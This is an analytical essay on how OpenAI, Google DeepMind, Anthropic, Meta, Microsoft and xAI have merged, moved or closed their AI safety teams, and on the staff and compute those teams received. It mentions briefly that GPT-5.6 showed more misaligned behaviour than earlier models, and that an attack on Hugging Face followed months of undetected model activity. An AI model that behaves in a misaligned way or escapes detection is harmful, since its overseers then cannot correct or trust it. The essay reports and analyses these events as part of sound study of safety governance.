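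OpenAI put the combined organisation under Glaese, its head of alignment. This is a point in favour of the merger, because she presumably understands the research she is supposed to protect. However, she reports to Mark Chen, the head of research, according to *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, aidatumpoint's commentary on the memo. Disputes between safety and research can therefore end up being decided by him.

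That week, OpenAI also launched GPT-5.6, its most capable model yet for autonomous coding, and said that it showed more worrying misaligned behaviour than earlier models. Achiam told colleagues that he was leaving. Fidji Simo, Altman's deputy, also told colleagues that she was leaving, giving up her full-time role after medical leave. Agarwal left the same month. Chen noted in Engadget's report on the merger that Preparedness still had a head.

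### The dispute over Preparedness

In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team and divided the team's work by subject. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, said that more capable technology called for "more robust" safeguards and that the restructuring would bring research, safety, security and model development closer together. CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* relays both the report and his comments.

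On 18 August, OpenAI denied the Financial Times report. A spokesperson told The Next Web that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain, "our head of safety". The company had not previously named the executive in charge of this work. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report by that date.

Both sides say the work continues, divided by subject among senior staff. They disagree about whether those staff still form a team called Preparedness.

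By the definition used here, OpenAI has probably absorbed the Preparedness team, even if its own account is accurate. Scandinaro had led all of Preparedness, and his new subject, AI that improves itself, is one of the three on OpenAI's list. The spokesperson named no new head of Preparedness, only subject leads under the executive responsible for all safety work. OpenAI could refute this by naming a head or showing that Preparedness has its own budget, but keeping the team's name wouldn't be enough.

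The work could still be done well after this kind of absorption. The main practical worry is risks that span subjects. A model that is fairly good at hacking and fairly good at improving itself might be more dangerous than either result alone suggests, so someone has to consider the two together. Jain could do this alongside the rest of her job, as could the Safety Advisory Group, which OpenAI had made responsible for risk governance in 2025. The spokesperson's published reply did not mention the group, so it is unclear whether the group still had that role after the merger.

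As of early December 2026, these August statements seem to be the latest detailed public account of the structure. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October in a dispute over how they had handled sensitive information, but the dispute did not clarify who runs Preparedness.

### How long teams and leaders lasted

Superalignment lasted a little over ten months, about a fifth of the time it had set itself to solve the problem. Mission Alignment lasted about 16 months. Preparedness lasted about 31 months if it ended in July 2026, though it had no publicly known head for ten or eleven of those months. AGI Readiness has no clear start date, so we don't know how long it lasted.

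The leaders' terms were even shorter. Scandinaro led Preparedness for about five months, Mądry for at least seven and Quiñonero Candela for about eight. Sutskever and Leike led Superalignment for ten months, and Achiam led Mission Alignment for 16. The median term was about eight months. With a major release roughly every 110 days, a typical leader saw about two before leaving the job.

Turnover was rapid outside the risk teams too. Denise Dresser, the chief revenue officer, also lasted about eight months. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists her departure with those of Simo and Brad Lightcap, a former chief operating officer, as OpenAI prepared to sell shares to the public. One source told Axios that insiders saw the departures as a long-overdue removal of underperforming leaders. Business Insider counted twelve executives who had left during 2026, according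 to The Next Web. Heidecke, whose safety job was closer to current products, lasted longer than most of the heads of long-term risk teams. He served about 20 months if he took over when his predecessor, Lilian Weng, left in November 2024.

### Which explanation fits

The table compares six changes, including two that replaced or removed a head without formally ending a team.

| Change | Did the leader leave first? | Commercial event nearby | What happened to the work |
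|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment closed, May 2024 | Yes, both leaders resigned within days of the end | Launch of GPT-4o in the same week | Moved into research, whose alignment lead left in August |
| Mądry reassigned, July 2024 | No, OpenAI moved him | None obvious | Continued under a new head |
| AGI Readiness closed, October 2024 | Yes, at almost the same time | A $6.6 billion funding round | Economic research stayed together; other work was split up |
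| Preparedness spread out, by April 2025 | Probably not; some authority had already moved | Launch of GPT-4.1 | Divided among several teams |
| Mission Alignment closed, early 2026 | No, Achiam received a new title | None obvious | Staff moved; no clear successor |
| Preparedness divided by subject, July 2026 | No, though Heidecke was leaving the level above | Preparations for a share sale | Continued under separate leads |

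Four of the six changes came near a commercial event, but OpenAI launches products so often that this is almost useless as evidence of commercial pressure. With a major release every 110 days, a date picked at random has about a 55% chance of falling within 30 days of a launch. Chance alone would therefore put about three of the six changes near one, and counting funding rounds or smaller releases would raise that number.

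In 2023 OpenAI had three safety teams whose work ran roughly from present to future risks: Safety Systems, Preparedness and Superalignment. Superalignment, which had the most distant subject, ended first, after ten months. Preparedness, which tested models as they arrived, lasted much longer. Safety Systems still had its name and an interim head in July 2026. One would expect this order if a company keeps the risk work that helps with current products and drops the rest. But three teams can end in six different orders, so this one had a one-in-six chance of occurring by luck.

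Fortune reported that the Superalignment team never received the compute it had been promised, and Leike said when he left that safety had come second to products. If both are right, the team was in trouble before its leaders resigned, as the commercial explanation predicts. There is no comparable public evidence about the later teams' compute before the change.

Founder disagreement also explains the closure of Superalignment well. Sutskever, who had tried to remove Altman, and his co-leader left in the same week, while Preparedness carried on under Mądry. But a leader's exit may not be what closes a team, because a shortage of resources may cause both the resignation and the closure. The same caution applies to Brundage's departure. Founder disagreement explains much less well what happened to Mission Alignment, whose head stayed with a new title, or the 2026 change to Preparedness.

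Ordinary reorganisation explains some of the rest. OpenAI replaced Mądry promptly, and the 2026 changes to safety came during an overhaul of the whole company. Altman had told staff to concentrate on ChatGPT and drop side projects, and OpenAI also closed a commercial product, its video app Sora. But in an ordinary reorganisation, the company would also fill a vacancy quickly, and Preparedness went most of a year without a known head.

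OpenAI described its 2024 and 2026 mergers as integration. The best evidence for this explanation is that people kept working on the same subjects after July 2026, and that OpenAI slowed its next model in August because of a cyber risk. OpenAI has not published the staff numbers or examples of earlier findings needed to test it. The company set up specialist teams in 2023, merged Superalignment into research in 2024, created Mission Alignment a few months later, spread out Preparedness by 2025, hired a head for it in early 2026 and divided its work again that summer. These reversals are hard to explain if either integration or separation was clearly better. Either arrangement might have worked better if OpenAI had kept it for longer.

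OpenAI may also have reorganised in response to a failure. The activity that led to the attack on Hugging Face had continued for months before anyone caught it. A company that discovered this might reasonably decide to move its risk staff closer to the engineers running the tests. There is no direct evidence for this explanation, since Mark Chen reportedly cited the pace of training and releases in his memo. Still, a reorganisation soon after a safety failure is not necessarily a retreat from safety.

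Conflict among leaders probably determined when Superalignment ended, but pressure to focus on current models and products better explains which kinds of risk work lasted. The 2026 merger could be an improvement, though its stated purpose depends on results that OpenAI has not made public.

### The missing comparison group

This evidence is a case series, a set of similar events examined without a comparison group. It can establish the order of events and disprove sweeping claims. The Mission Alignment case disproves the claim that OpenAI closes a risk team only after its leader quits. The April 2025 changes show that Preparedness had already lost its single structure once when the Financial Times reported its end.

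The record can't show whether OpenAI closes risk teams unusually often, because that requires knowing how long its other teams last. According to Obsolete, the company grew from about 770 employees when the board dismissed Altman in November 2023 to about 1,700 a year later. A company growing that fast will reorganise its teams many times.

An invented example shows how much the missing figure matters. Suppose 40% of all teams at OpenAI close or merge in a typical year, whatever they work on. Superalignment, Preparedness and Mission Alignment, the three teams with known starting dates, would then all have ended by August 2026 with a probability of about 36%, which is unremarkable. If the normal rate is only 15% a year, the probability falls to about 4%, and the risk teams start to look singled out. (The calculation treats the three endings as independent and accepts that Preparedness ended.)

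The endings weren't independent, which further weakens any statistical conclusion. Altman was chief executive for almost the whole period, projects moved from AGI Readiness to Mission Alignment, and one reorganisation could affect several teams. The sample is also skewed towards safety teams that closed, because journalists seldom report that an advertising or infrastructure team has merged with another, or that a risk team has kept its budget for three years. A fairer test would record the size and purpose of every team OpenAI had at the end of 2023 and follow them all, but only OpenAI has the records to do this.

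## The record at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

Five other companies offer a rough comparison with OpenAI. Google DeepMind has had a long-term risk team for at least nine years, and Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, has several. Microsoft and Meta closed teams that worked mostly on present harms. Former employees of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, say it no longer has a working safety team. The companies differ in too many ways for the comparison to isolate a single cause, but it rules out some simple explanations.

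### Google DeepMind's alignment team

DeepMind began as an independent London laboratory in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. By 2017 DeepMind had a safety team, which worked with OpenAI on training models from human feedback. Rohin Shah, who now leads the AGI Safety and Alignment Team, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast in December 2025 that safety was one of the reasons Demis Hassabis co-founded the company. As evidence that DeepMind cares about safety, he said it had paid for a safety team for years without having to.

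In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other large AI research group. Hassabis ran the combined research but had no control over how AI products reached users, an arrangement The Information called a mistake. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, changed this in October 2024 by moving the team behind the Gemini chatbot from the search and ads unit into DeepMind. The alignment team stayed inside research, but DeepMind now had a product to run. By August 2026 the Gemini app had more than 950 million monthly users, according to staff memos from Pichai and Hassabis that Google published in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*.

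The team kept its mandate through both changes. In *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, Shah, Farquhar and Dragan (2024) called it the company's main team for technical approaches to existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. Shah and Farquhar (2026) use almost the same words in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, but the team's work has changed. They write that it is now in the "midgame" and focuses more on "landing things in production", which means getting its methods into the Gemini models and the systems around them.

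The clearest example is a newer line of work called Deep Alignment. The team used to prefer conceptual approaches that it thought could scale to superintelligence. It avoided Gemini's current priorities because they took a lot of effort and seemed a poor guide to future risks. Under Deep Alignment, it looks for projects likely to help with future systems too, then works with the Gemini teams to put them into production. Shah and Farquhar give reasons unrelated to revenue. They argue that today's models may be similar to those that will soon speed up AI research, so progress on them could carry over, and that early choices in training may affect later models. If AI starts to drive its own development soon, near-future versions of Gemini are the ones that most need to be aligned.

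Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, followed the same pattern. In 2024 the interpretability group was working on sparse autoencoders, a method for separating a model's internal activity into features that people can understand. It tried the method on practical tasks, got mostly negative results and moved most of its effort elsewhere. One of its next projects was probes, small classifiers that can flag likely misuse from a model's internal activity. The group helped add probes to Gemini's protections.

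Installing the probes was difficult because they affect many parts of the system that runs Gemini. Shah and Farquhar credit Google's Frontier Safety Framework with getting the company to start on such protections well before it needed them. This is a concrete example of the capacity to plan ahead, though it comes from the team's own account of its success.

Work on the framework has also spread. Frontier Safety was one of the team's two halves in 2024, but by 2026 "a huge number of teams across Google" shared the work. OpenAI spread out Preparedness in a similar way, though Google DeepMind's original team kept its leader and some of the work. Shallow Review's *Google Deepmind*, an outside survey, lists groups for risk assessment, mitigations and loss of control among the company's safety teams.

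The team still does some research with no obvious use in Gemini or other products. It studies debate, in which AI systems argue against each other so that a weaker judge can supervise them. It also works on a mathematical theory of agents and prepares for models that no longer reason in text people can read.

In the interview, Shah explains why research that fits the product has an advantage. Gemini is a single set of model weights that has to meet perhaps 100 requirements, such as following instructions, speaking many languages and running fast. A training change that makes the model safer may unexpectedly make it worse at meeting another requirement, so the company can make only a few safety changes at a time. Filters outside the model are easier to update, but they can't solve every problem.

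He advises outside safety advocates to think of an AI company as "apathetic" rather than hostile, tell it exactly what to do, and show that doing it won't harm anything else. He says his own team increasingly needs people who will do the obvious thing and get it working, more than people who want to find the ideal method and write a paper about it.

If only a few safety changes can get in, those that do little harm to the product will tend to get in first. This favors some kinds of risk research over others even if no executive objects to any of it, but it doesn't necessarily make the team short-sighted. Shah says in a passage reprinted in *Rohin Shah on AGI Safety* that the team usually looks between three months and five years ahead. The upper end of that range is longer than the four years Superalignment gave itself.

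### Google's responsibility staff move in, then out

Google has treated another group of risk staff differently. In April 2024 it moved the Responsible AI teams in its research division into DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled", according to *Building for our AI future*. It had recently moved other responsibility teams to a central Trust and Safety group. Just over two years later, Google decided to move a responsibility team out of DeepMind.

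The decision was part of a larger reorganization. On 5 August 2026 Hassabis gave up daily management of DeepMind to become its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the chief technology officer, took over and now reports to Pichai. He runs Gemini development, frontier research, and the app and developer teams. Nolan (2026) noted in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* that Google's next flagship model had missed its June launch date and that senior researchers had left for OpenAI and Anthropic. Reuters reported in *Inside The Google Executive Moves That Led To its Big AI Reshuffle* (2026) that Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, had urged DeepMind staff in April to move faster.

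Kavukcuoglu promised that DeepMind's mission to build AI responsibly would not change. But in a message quoted in Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026), he said his main focus was delivering the Gemini roadmap and called for "absolute intention and velocity". A Google spokesperson told Reuters reporter Cai that Hassabis would work on the effects of AGI on society and have few direct reports. Hassabis, the founder most closely associated with DeepMind's safety work, can still advise on it but no longer manages the organisation that does it.

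The day after the announcement, staff heard at a meeting that some teams would leave DeepMind for corporate Google. Reuters called the changes a further erosion of the laboratory's autonomy. Later that month the Wall Street Journal reported that DeepMind's AI Responsibility team, about 90 people, was moving to Global Affairs, the unit that runs lobbying and public policy. According to the summary in Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind's 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026), the team tests Google's models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and studies chatbots' psychological effects on users. It therefore covers both long-term risk and product safety.

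Staff told managers that the move would make them less independent and let them see less of what the Gemini teams were building. Google refused some requests to transfer to research groups staying in DeepMind. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) adds that employees worried about missing cybersecurity threats in new models. Helen King, the vice-president in charge of the team, replied that its work, headcount, computing resources and access to DeepMind would not change and that it could still publish its research. Darth Sahara's *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (2026) reports these assurances and Google's explanation that bringing its responsibility teams together would give them more influence over models and products.

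If King's assurances hold, the team keeps its task, leader and staff, so this is a change of reporting line rather than absorption. Moving the team away from the managers who answer for Gemini's progress would normally count as separation. But the team is moving into a lobbying unit, which needs legislators to believe that the company's models are safe and so has its own reasons to dislike an alarming test result.

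The arrangement isn't entirely new. Tom Lue, a vice-president at DeepMind, oversees its legal, public policy, and frontier safety and governance teams, according to his biography on Stanford's website. Google had therefore already put some risk staff under the same executive as its policy staff, but within DeepMind.

In 2024 Google said it wanted responsibility staff close to the models, and in 2026 it said it wanted them close to one another. These explanations conflict, but both could be sincere, since each arrangement has advantages. Readers can judge the move by whether the team still gets early access to unreleased models and still publishes results that embarrass the company.

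### Anthropic's four kinds of risk team

Anthropic divides the work among several groups, some closer to its products than others. Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024 and joined Anthropic within weeks to lead alignment work, reporting to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer. Chris Olah, another co-founder, has led interpretability. Both groups are part of research.

The Frontier Red Team, led by Logan Graham, looks for dangerous capabilities in areas such as hacking and biology. It developed within the policy organisation under a third co-founder, Jack Clark. In March 2026 the company moved it, along with teams that study the economic and social effects of AI, into the new Anthropic Institute, which Clark leads. The Safeguards team is the closest to product. It writes rules for using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, builds filters to block misuse and acts against accounts that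 break the rules.

The red team's history makes Google's recent move look less alarming. The red team's researchers tested models before release while they belonged to a policy organisation, so working in one doesn't have to cut testers off from the models. But Google's responsibility staff are joining the policy arm of a very large company, while Clark helped to found Anthropic and can probably insist on access more easily.

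Putting founders in charge also concentrates power. In 2025 Kaplan was both chief science officer and Responsible Scaling Officer, so the executive who oversaw alignment research was also responsible for applying the company's safety framework. This can work well if that person takes risk seriously, but it offers little protection if they don't.

Continuity at Anthropic has been good so far. Interpretability has had its own group since the company's early years, and I know of no public record of Anthropic closing any of these four teams. There has been some turnover, including the resignation in February 2026 of Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* says that Anthropic arguably spends more time than anyone on how models could go wrong, yet works just as hard to make them more capable. By its count, the company released five major models in a year.

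Anthropic has also never had to choose which teams to keep in a bad year, because its money and staff have grown quickly since it was founded. It doesn't publish a full organisation chart, so outsiders can read the teams' papers but can't see who sets each team's budget or whose view prevails when a safeguards manager and a product manager disagree.

### What Microsoft and Meta closed in 2023

Microsoft's Ethics and Society team had about 30 members in 2020, including engineers and designers who helped product teams apply the company's AI principles. Platformer reported that a reorganisation in October 2022 cut the team to about seven people, and that Microsoft dismissed the remaining members in March 2023, during a round of 10,000 job cuts. According to a recording Platformer obtained, an executive told the team in 2022 that Microsoft's leaders were pressing hard to get OpenAI's newest models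 to customers quickly.

Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI, which it had set up in 2019 to write rules and oversee how the company applied them. Microsoft said at the time that it had been adding responsible-AI staff in that office and in product teams. The work therefore moved to a policy office and to specialists spread through the company, without the group that had connected the two. Former members of that group told Platformer that making this connection had been their main job, because product teams often couldn't see how the office's principles applied to what they were building.

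Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023. Most members moved to its generative AI product group, and others went to AI infrastructure. Meta said they would continue to support responsible AI across the company. Unlike Microsoft, Meta mostly moved its people closer to model development. By early 2026 its newer Superintelligence Labs had a director of alignment, Summer Yue, but Meta has not published enough about her staff, budget or reporting line to show whether it now has a long-term risk team.

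These teams worked mostly on harms that users could already see, such as biased or offensive output, yet two rich companies closed them just as competition in generative AI began to grow quickly. Working on more distant harms therefore seems unlikely to protect a central team from closure.

One weakness in that argument is that work on present harms suits product teams better than alignment research does, partly because each product has its own problems. A company might sensibly spread out its fairness specialists and still keep its alignment researchers together. The two closures are good evidence that central teams are vulnerable when companies rush to launch products, but weak evidence about whether the work suffered. Judging that would require records of what the specialists did in their new jobs, which neither company has published.

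### xAI after the departures of early 2026

At xAI, too, a founder led safety. Jimmy Ba ran both research and safety until he announced on 10 February 2026 that he was leaving, according to Fortune's *Half of xAI founding team has left Elon Musk's AI company* (2026). By then six of the 12 founders had left. Three people who had led parts of the safety work, Norman Mu, Vincent Stark and Alex Chen, also left around the turn of the year. Mu's team had overseen the company's first Risk Management Framework, its version of a safety framework, which remained after Mu left.

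Former employees told The Verge that xAI neglected safety. One said that there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company" and that Musk considered safety measures a form of censorship, according to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*. AIChief's *Unpacking xAI's Mass Exodus*, which reprints The Verge's article, quotes a description of safety at xAI as "a dead org". It also lists the four main divisions in Musk's new structure: the core Grok model and voice; coding; images and video; and a project to imitate whole companies in software. None has safety in its name, though staff in any of them could be working on it.

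Musk said that some of the departures were part of a restructuring to "improve speed of execution". MEXC's *Everyone's job is safety* (2026) took its title from his reply to the criticism. Making safety everyone's job, with no specialist team, is the most complete form of integration. If the former employees are right about Musk's attitude, xAI didn't meet Rasmussen's conditions for merging safety into ordinary management.

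The sources are few and mostly anonymous, and unhappy former employees may exaggerate. Public events partly support their accounts. Regulators were already responding to the widespread use of Grok to undress people in images without their consent. Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) describes a lawsuit by a former engineer, Devin Kim, who says xAI dismissed him in September 2025 before he could present safety problems to its leaders. If his allegation is true, the trouble began well before Ba left.

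Nearly all of this concerns product safety. It isn't clear who took over Ba's safety duties or who tests whether Grok will help with weapons or cyberattacks, so there is too little public information to judge how much long-term risk work xAI still does.

### The positions compared

The table includes OpenAI so that all six companies can be compared directly.

| Company | Position of risk staff | Reporting line | Continuity | Main source of revenue |
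|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Alignment and interpretability inside research; red team in the Anthropic Institute; safeguards close to product | Largely to co-founders; unclear for safeguards | Main groups have carried on since they began | Access to Claude |
| Google DeepMind | Alignment inside research; responsibility team moving to Global Affairs in September 2026 | Research under Kavukcuoglu, who reports to Pichai; responsibility team under the policy arm | Safety team since at least 2017 | Google's advertising and cloud business |
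| Meta | Mostly spread through AI and product groups after 2023 | Not clear | Central team ended in November 2023; an alignment director by 2026 | Advertising |
| Microsoft | A policy office, with specialists in product teams | Policy office separate from product; specialists report to product managers | Ethics and Society ended in March 2023; policy office since 2019 | Software and cloud services |
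| OpenAI | Inside research since July 2026 | Vice-president of research and safety, then the chief research officer | Three teams ended; a fourth in dispute | ChatGPT and access to its models |
| xAI | No safety division among the four announced in 2026 | Not clear | Several safety leaders left by February 2026 | Grok subscriptions and the social network X |

Where a team sits in a company doesn't predict very well whether it will last. DeepMind's alignment team, which has lasted longest, sits inside research, but so did OpenAI's Superalignment staff after the company dissolved their team. At Microsoft, the policy office lasted longer than a team that worked with engineers, while Google is moving a team into a policy office against some team members' wishes.

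### Why some teams last

Having founders involved seems to help a safety team last. DeepMind's safety team began under its founders, and one of them, Shane Legg, signed the company's 2025 statement on AGI safety, *Taking a responsible path to AGI*, alongside the safety leads (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025). At Anthropic, founders run much of the risk work. But OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever led Superalignment, which lasted ten months, and xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba led safety there. Neither controlled his company, since Sutskever had lost a struggle with Altman and Ba worked for Musk.

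So a founder protects a team only while that founder has power and wants to use it. If DeepMind's alignment team depended on Hassabis for protection, it should begin to lose people, computing time or independence over the next year or two. If it carries on unchanged under Kavukcuoglu, protecting the team has probably become part of how DeepMind works.

Revenue from another business is a weaker explanation. Google, Microsoft and Meta all earn their money elsewhere, which in theory lets them be patient, but only Google has a long-term team with a long public record. Among the three companies that depend mainly on AI, only Anthropic has kept its teams running without a break. A profitable parent company also has its own demands, and Google has spent years pushing DeepMind's work into its products.

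The argument that teams last when their research improves the product has better support, and it matches the prediction from the hypothetical example about a month of compute. DeepMind's alignment team shifted towards Gemini and kept its mandate. At OpenAI, training from human feedback began as alignment research and became a standard way to make chatbots useful, while the company disbanded the team it had set up to work on superintelligence. At Anthropic, work on misuse filters helps the company sell Claude to cautious customers.

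The August 2026 changes at Google allow a closer comparison because they involve two risk teams under the same executives. Google moved out the team that tests models and studies their effects. None of the reports describes a similar move for Shah's team, which had spent two years getting its methods into Gemini. Google may have had other reasons, such as wanting responsibility teams together, but the difference is consistent with teams being less likely to be moved when their methods are used in the product.

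Microsoft closed its Ethics and Society team even though it worked directly with product teams. Being useful to the product may therefore protect a team only when the product's builders want its work. They want methods that make a model behave better, but reviews that find problems shortly before a launch mostly give them more work, even if customers benefit in the end. If so, alignment research is the most secure part of a risk programme, and independent testing is the most vulnerable unless a law or a customer requires it.

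Cause and effect could also run the other way, because a team that survives for years learns how the company works and gets better at producing research it can use. Shah and Farquhar attribute their own shift to what they expect future models to be like, and they may be entirely right. A team under pressure to be useful would make much the same choices as one convinced that current models are the right ones to study.

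The sample is also tiny. If two of the six companies count as having kept their long-term teams, a trait shared by exactly two companies has a one in 15 chance of matching them by luck, because there are 15 possible pairs. Testing three such traits raises the chance of at least one match to almost one in five. None of the explanations here matches the pair exactly.

If the product explanation is right, a team's survival is weak evidence that its most long-term work continues. DeepMind's team still studies debate and the theory of agents, but most of the recent debate research is unpublished, and neither of the team's summaries gives the share of staff on each subject. The team could move half its researchers from long-term risks to Gemini without changing its name, leader or stated mandate.

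## How much staff, computing power and money the teams received

When a company moves researchers from distant risks to current products, its organisation chart can stay the same, but its allocation of staff and chips changes. Outsiders seldom see figures for either. The best-known figure comes from a promise about computing power that OpenAI made in 2023, and even the team expecting that computing power never learned exactly how much it would get.

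### OpenAI's 20% pledge

When OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023, in *Introducing Superalignment*, it promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" for aligning superintelligence. The plan depended more on compute than on staff because the team wanted to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a human one, then use vast amounts of compute to scale up its work.

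*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), written after OpenAI closed the team, draws on about six people who knew the team's work. They said that the team's computing budget never came close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter. Researchers could ask for "flex" compute for new projects between budget meetings, but executives routinely refused the team's requests. The team published a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said the shortage had held back its more ambitious ideas. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

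The anonymous sources disagreed about when the shortage began. Five said it got worse after the attempt to remove Altman in November 2023, when the team lost the active help of Sutskever, its only member with enough influence to win arguments about compute. One said it had existed from the start. The timing helps explain why the team failed, because an early shortage suggests that OpenAI never gave this work high priority, while a later one suggests that the fight among its leaders did more of the damage.

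One source also told Kahn that OpenAI never explained how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and the rest in the fourth. A budget far below 20% would break a promise of 20% every year, but it might be consistent with 5% a year and would certainly be consistent with delivering most of the compute after July 2026. The refused requests are therefore stronger evidence than the missed percentage, because they show the team had uses for compute that OpenAI wouldn't give it.

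It was also unclear who should receive the compute. OpenAI pledged it to the problem of aligning superintelligence, called the new team its "chief basic research bet" and expected many other teams to contribute. Under that wording, OpenAI could count work on the problem done elsewhere in the company, and could still keep the pledge after closing the team. It could not count its work on the safety of current models, such as ChatGPT, because it had described that work as additional.

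### Why the base matters

The words "to date" limit the pledge to the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The South China Morning Post omitted them from its report, which made the pledge sound like a fifth of everything OpenAI would secure over four years.

If OpenAI's total compute triples every year, a fifth of its 2023 stock would be 6.7% of the total after one year, 2.2% after two and 0.7% after three. Tripling is an assumption, but a reasonable one. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, estimates that OpenAI's compute spending grows about threefold a year, and compute may grow faster than spending because newer chips do more for the same money.

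The table gives the four-year total for each of three readings. One unit is a year's use of all the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023. For simplicity, OpenAI's total stays constant within each year, so it has 1 unit in the first year, then 3, 9 and 27, for a total of 40.

| Reading of the pledge | Units over four years | Share of OpenAI's total |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of all compute over the four years | 8 | 20% |
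| 20% of the 2023 stock, every year | 0.8 | 2% |
| 5% of the 2023 stock, every year | 0.2 | 0.5% |

The largest reading is 40 times the smallest. All three could appear in a headline as "20%".

A pledge tied to an old stock of compute also gets easier to keep the longer a company waits, because its total compute grows. On the same assumptions, OpenAI could deliver all 0.8 units in the fourth year with 3% of that year's compute. The delay would make the research less useful, because late results can't influence the models a company trains in the meantime.

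*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model of a lab that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers, while a regulator limits how much service customers can lose. In the baseline case, the lab does best by moving compute from customers to safety research early on, which supports the case for early investment in safety. This policy cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14%, depending on the risk assumed at full speed. Because those starting figures are assumptions, the finding about timing deserves more weight than the size of the reductions.

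Gan also modeled promising a constant share of compute before anyone knows which safety techniques will work. Promising early did little harm in the model unless safety work also advanced capabilities. If that holds in practice, uncertainty about future research is a weak reason for a company to keep its pledge vague.

A fifth of the computing power OpenAI had in 2023 might have been plenty for 25 people, however large the rest of the company became, so a falling share doesn't prove neglect. The share is a guide to a company's priorities, but the experiments its researchers can run depend on the absolute amount.

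### Counting people

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024, told Goldman that about 30 people there had worked on AGI safety and that only about 16 remained by August. He was estimating from outside the company, four months after leaving, and there was no published list behind the numbers. Goldman's article names ten researchers who had left, including Sutskever and Leike, so readers can check much of the fall. The number who remained is harder to check because it depends on how broadly AGI safety is defined, and Kokotajlo said that some former Superalignment staff had moved to teams where they could do similar work.

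OpenAI's growth matters here as much as the departures. Thirty people were about 4% of its staff in November 2023, and 16 would be just under 1% a year later, when the company had more than doubled in size. Had nobody left, the share would still have fallen to less than 2%. (The dates don't match exactly, so these are rough figures.)

Counts from different companies are even harder to compare. Google's responsibility team had about 90 people in 2026, more than three times as many as Superalignment had when it ended. But Google's team also handles product safety. Its staff who test for biological and nuclear risks would be a fairer comparison, though press reports don't give their number separately.

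Outsiders can count papers more easily than staff, but a company controls what its researchers can publish. Kokotajlo described a "chilling effect" on OpenAI staff who tried to publish research on AGI risk, and said that the communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what was appropriate to publish. A fall in publications could mean less research or less permission to publish it. It could also mean that a team is doing other work, as at Google DeepMind, where the alignment team has shifted effort from papers to getting its methods into Gemini.

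### Anthropic's 6%

Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that safety work had used about 6% of its AI research and development compute between 13 and 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

This 6% and OpenAI's 20% don't show that Anthropic does less, because Anthropic was measuring compute it had used, while OpenAI was promising compute it would provide. The 6% is also a share of research compute, which excludes the chips that serve customers. It covers only one week, and a single large training run could change the share considerably.

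Anthropic itself cautioned that safety's share of compute doesn't measure the company's total effort, because safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家. That is fair for work such as interviewing experts about biological weapons, but less convincing for the kind of alignment research Superalignment planned, since compute was what that team lacked most.

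Josh You estimates Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for July to September 2026. If the July week was typical and research had used all of that compute, 6% would come to just under $600 million for the quarter. This is a rough upper limit, and the true amount is lower because much of the compute served customers. Even a third of the upper limit, about $200 million, would be nearly half of Anthropic's entire 2023 compute bill of $433 million.

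Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the figures as a way for the public and governments to follow what AI companies are doing. The company plans to bring in outside evaluators, give them access comparable to that of its own risk-assessment teams, and have them monitor measures like these. A series of such figures, checked by outsiders, would be much more informative than figures for one week in July.

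### The compute Anthropic has promised to buy

Anthropic filed documents for its sale of shares in October and November 2026. Reports based on them give totals for its future compute commitments ranging from $276 billion to $901 billion, mostly because they differ on what to include.

Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, gives the lowest total, which covers only the minimum that Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft. Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*, counts leases that Anthropic had signed by the end of June but not yet started using. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, starts with $417 billion of deals beginning in 2026 or 2027 and adds $125–150 billion for later capacity. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, estimates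 roughly $800 billion.

Anthropic's October filing left the total for its compute commitments blank. The company put the total at $895.4 billion on 2 November (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*) and raised it to $900.9 billion eight days later (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045*). The second figure is the latest and broadest, so it is the best one to use for the commitments as a whole.

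Safety spending is better compared with quarterly compute costs than with this total, because the payments run until 2045. About half fall due before the end of 2030, including $70.7 billion in the 12 months after September 2026.

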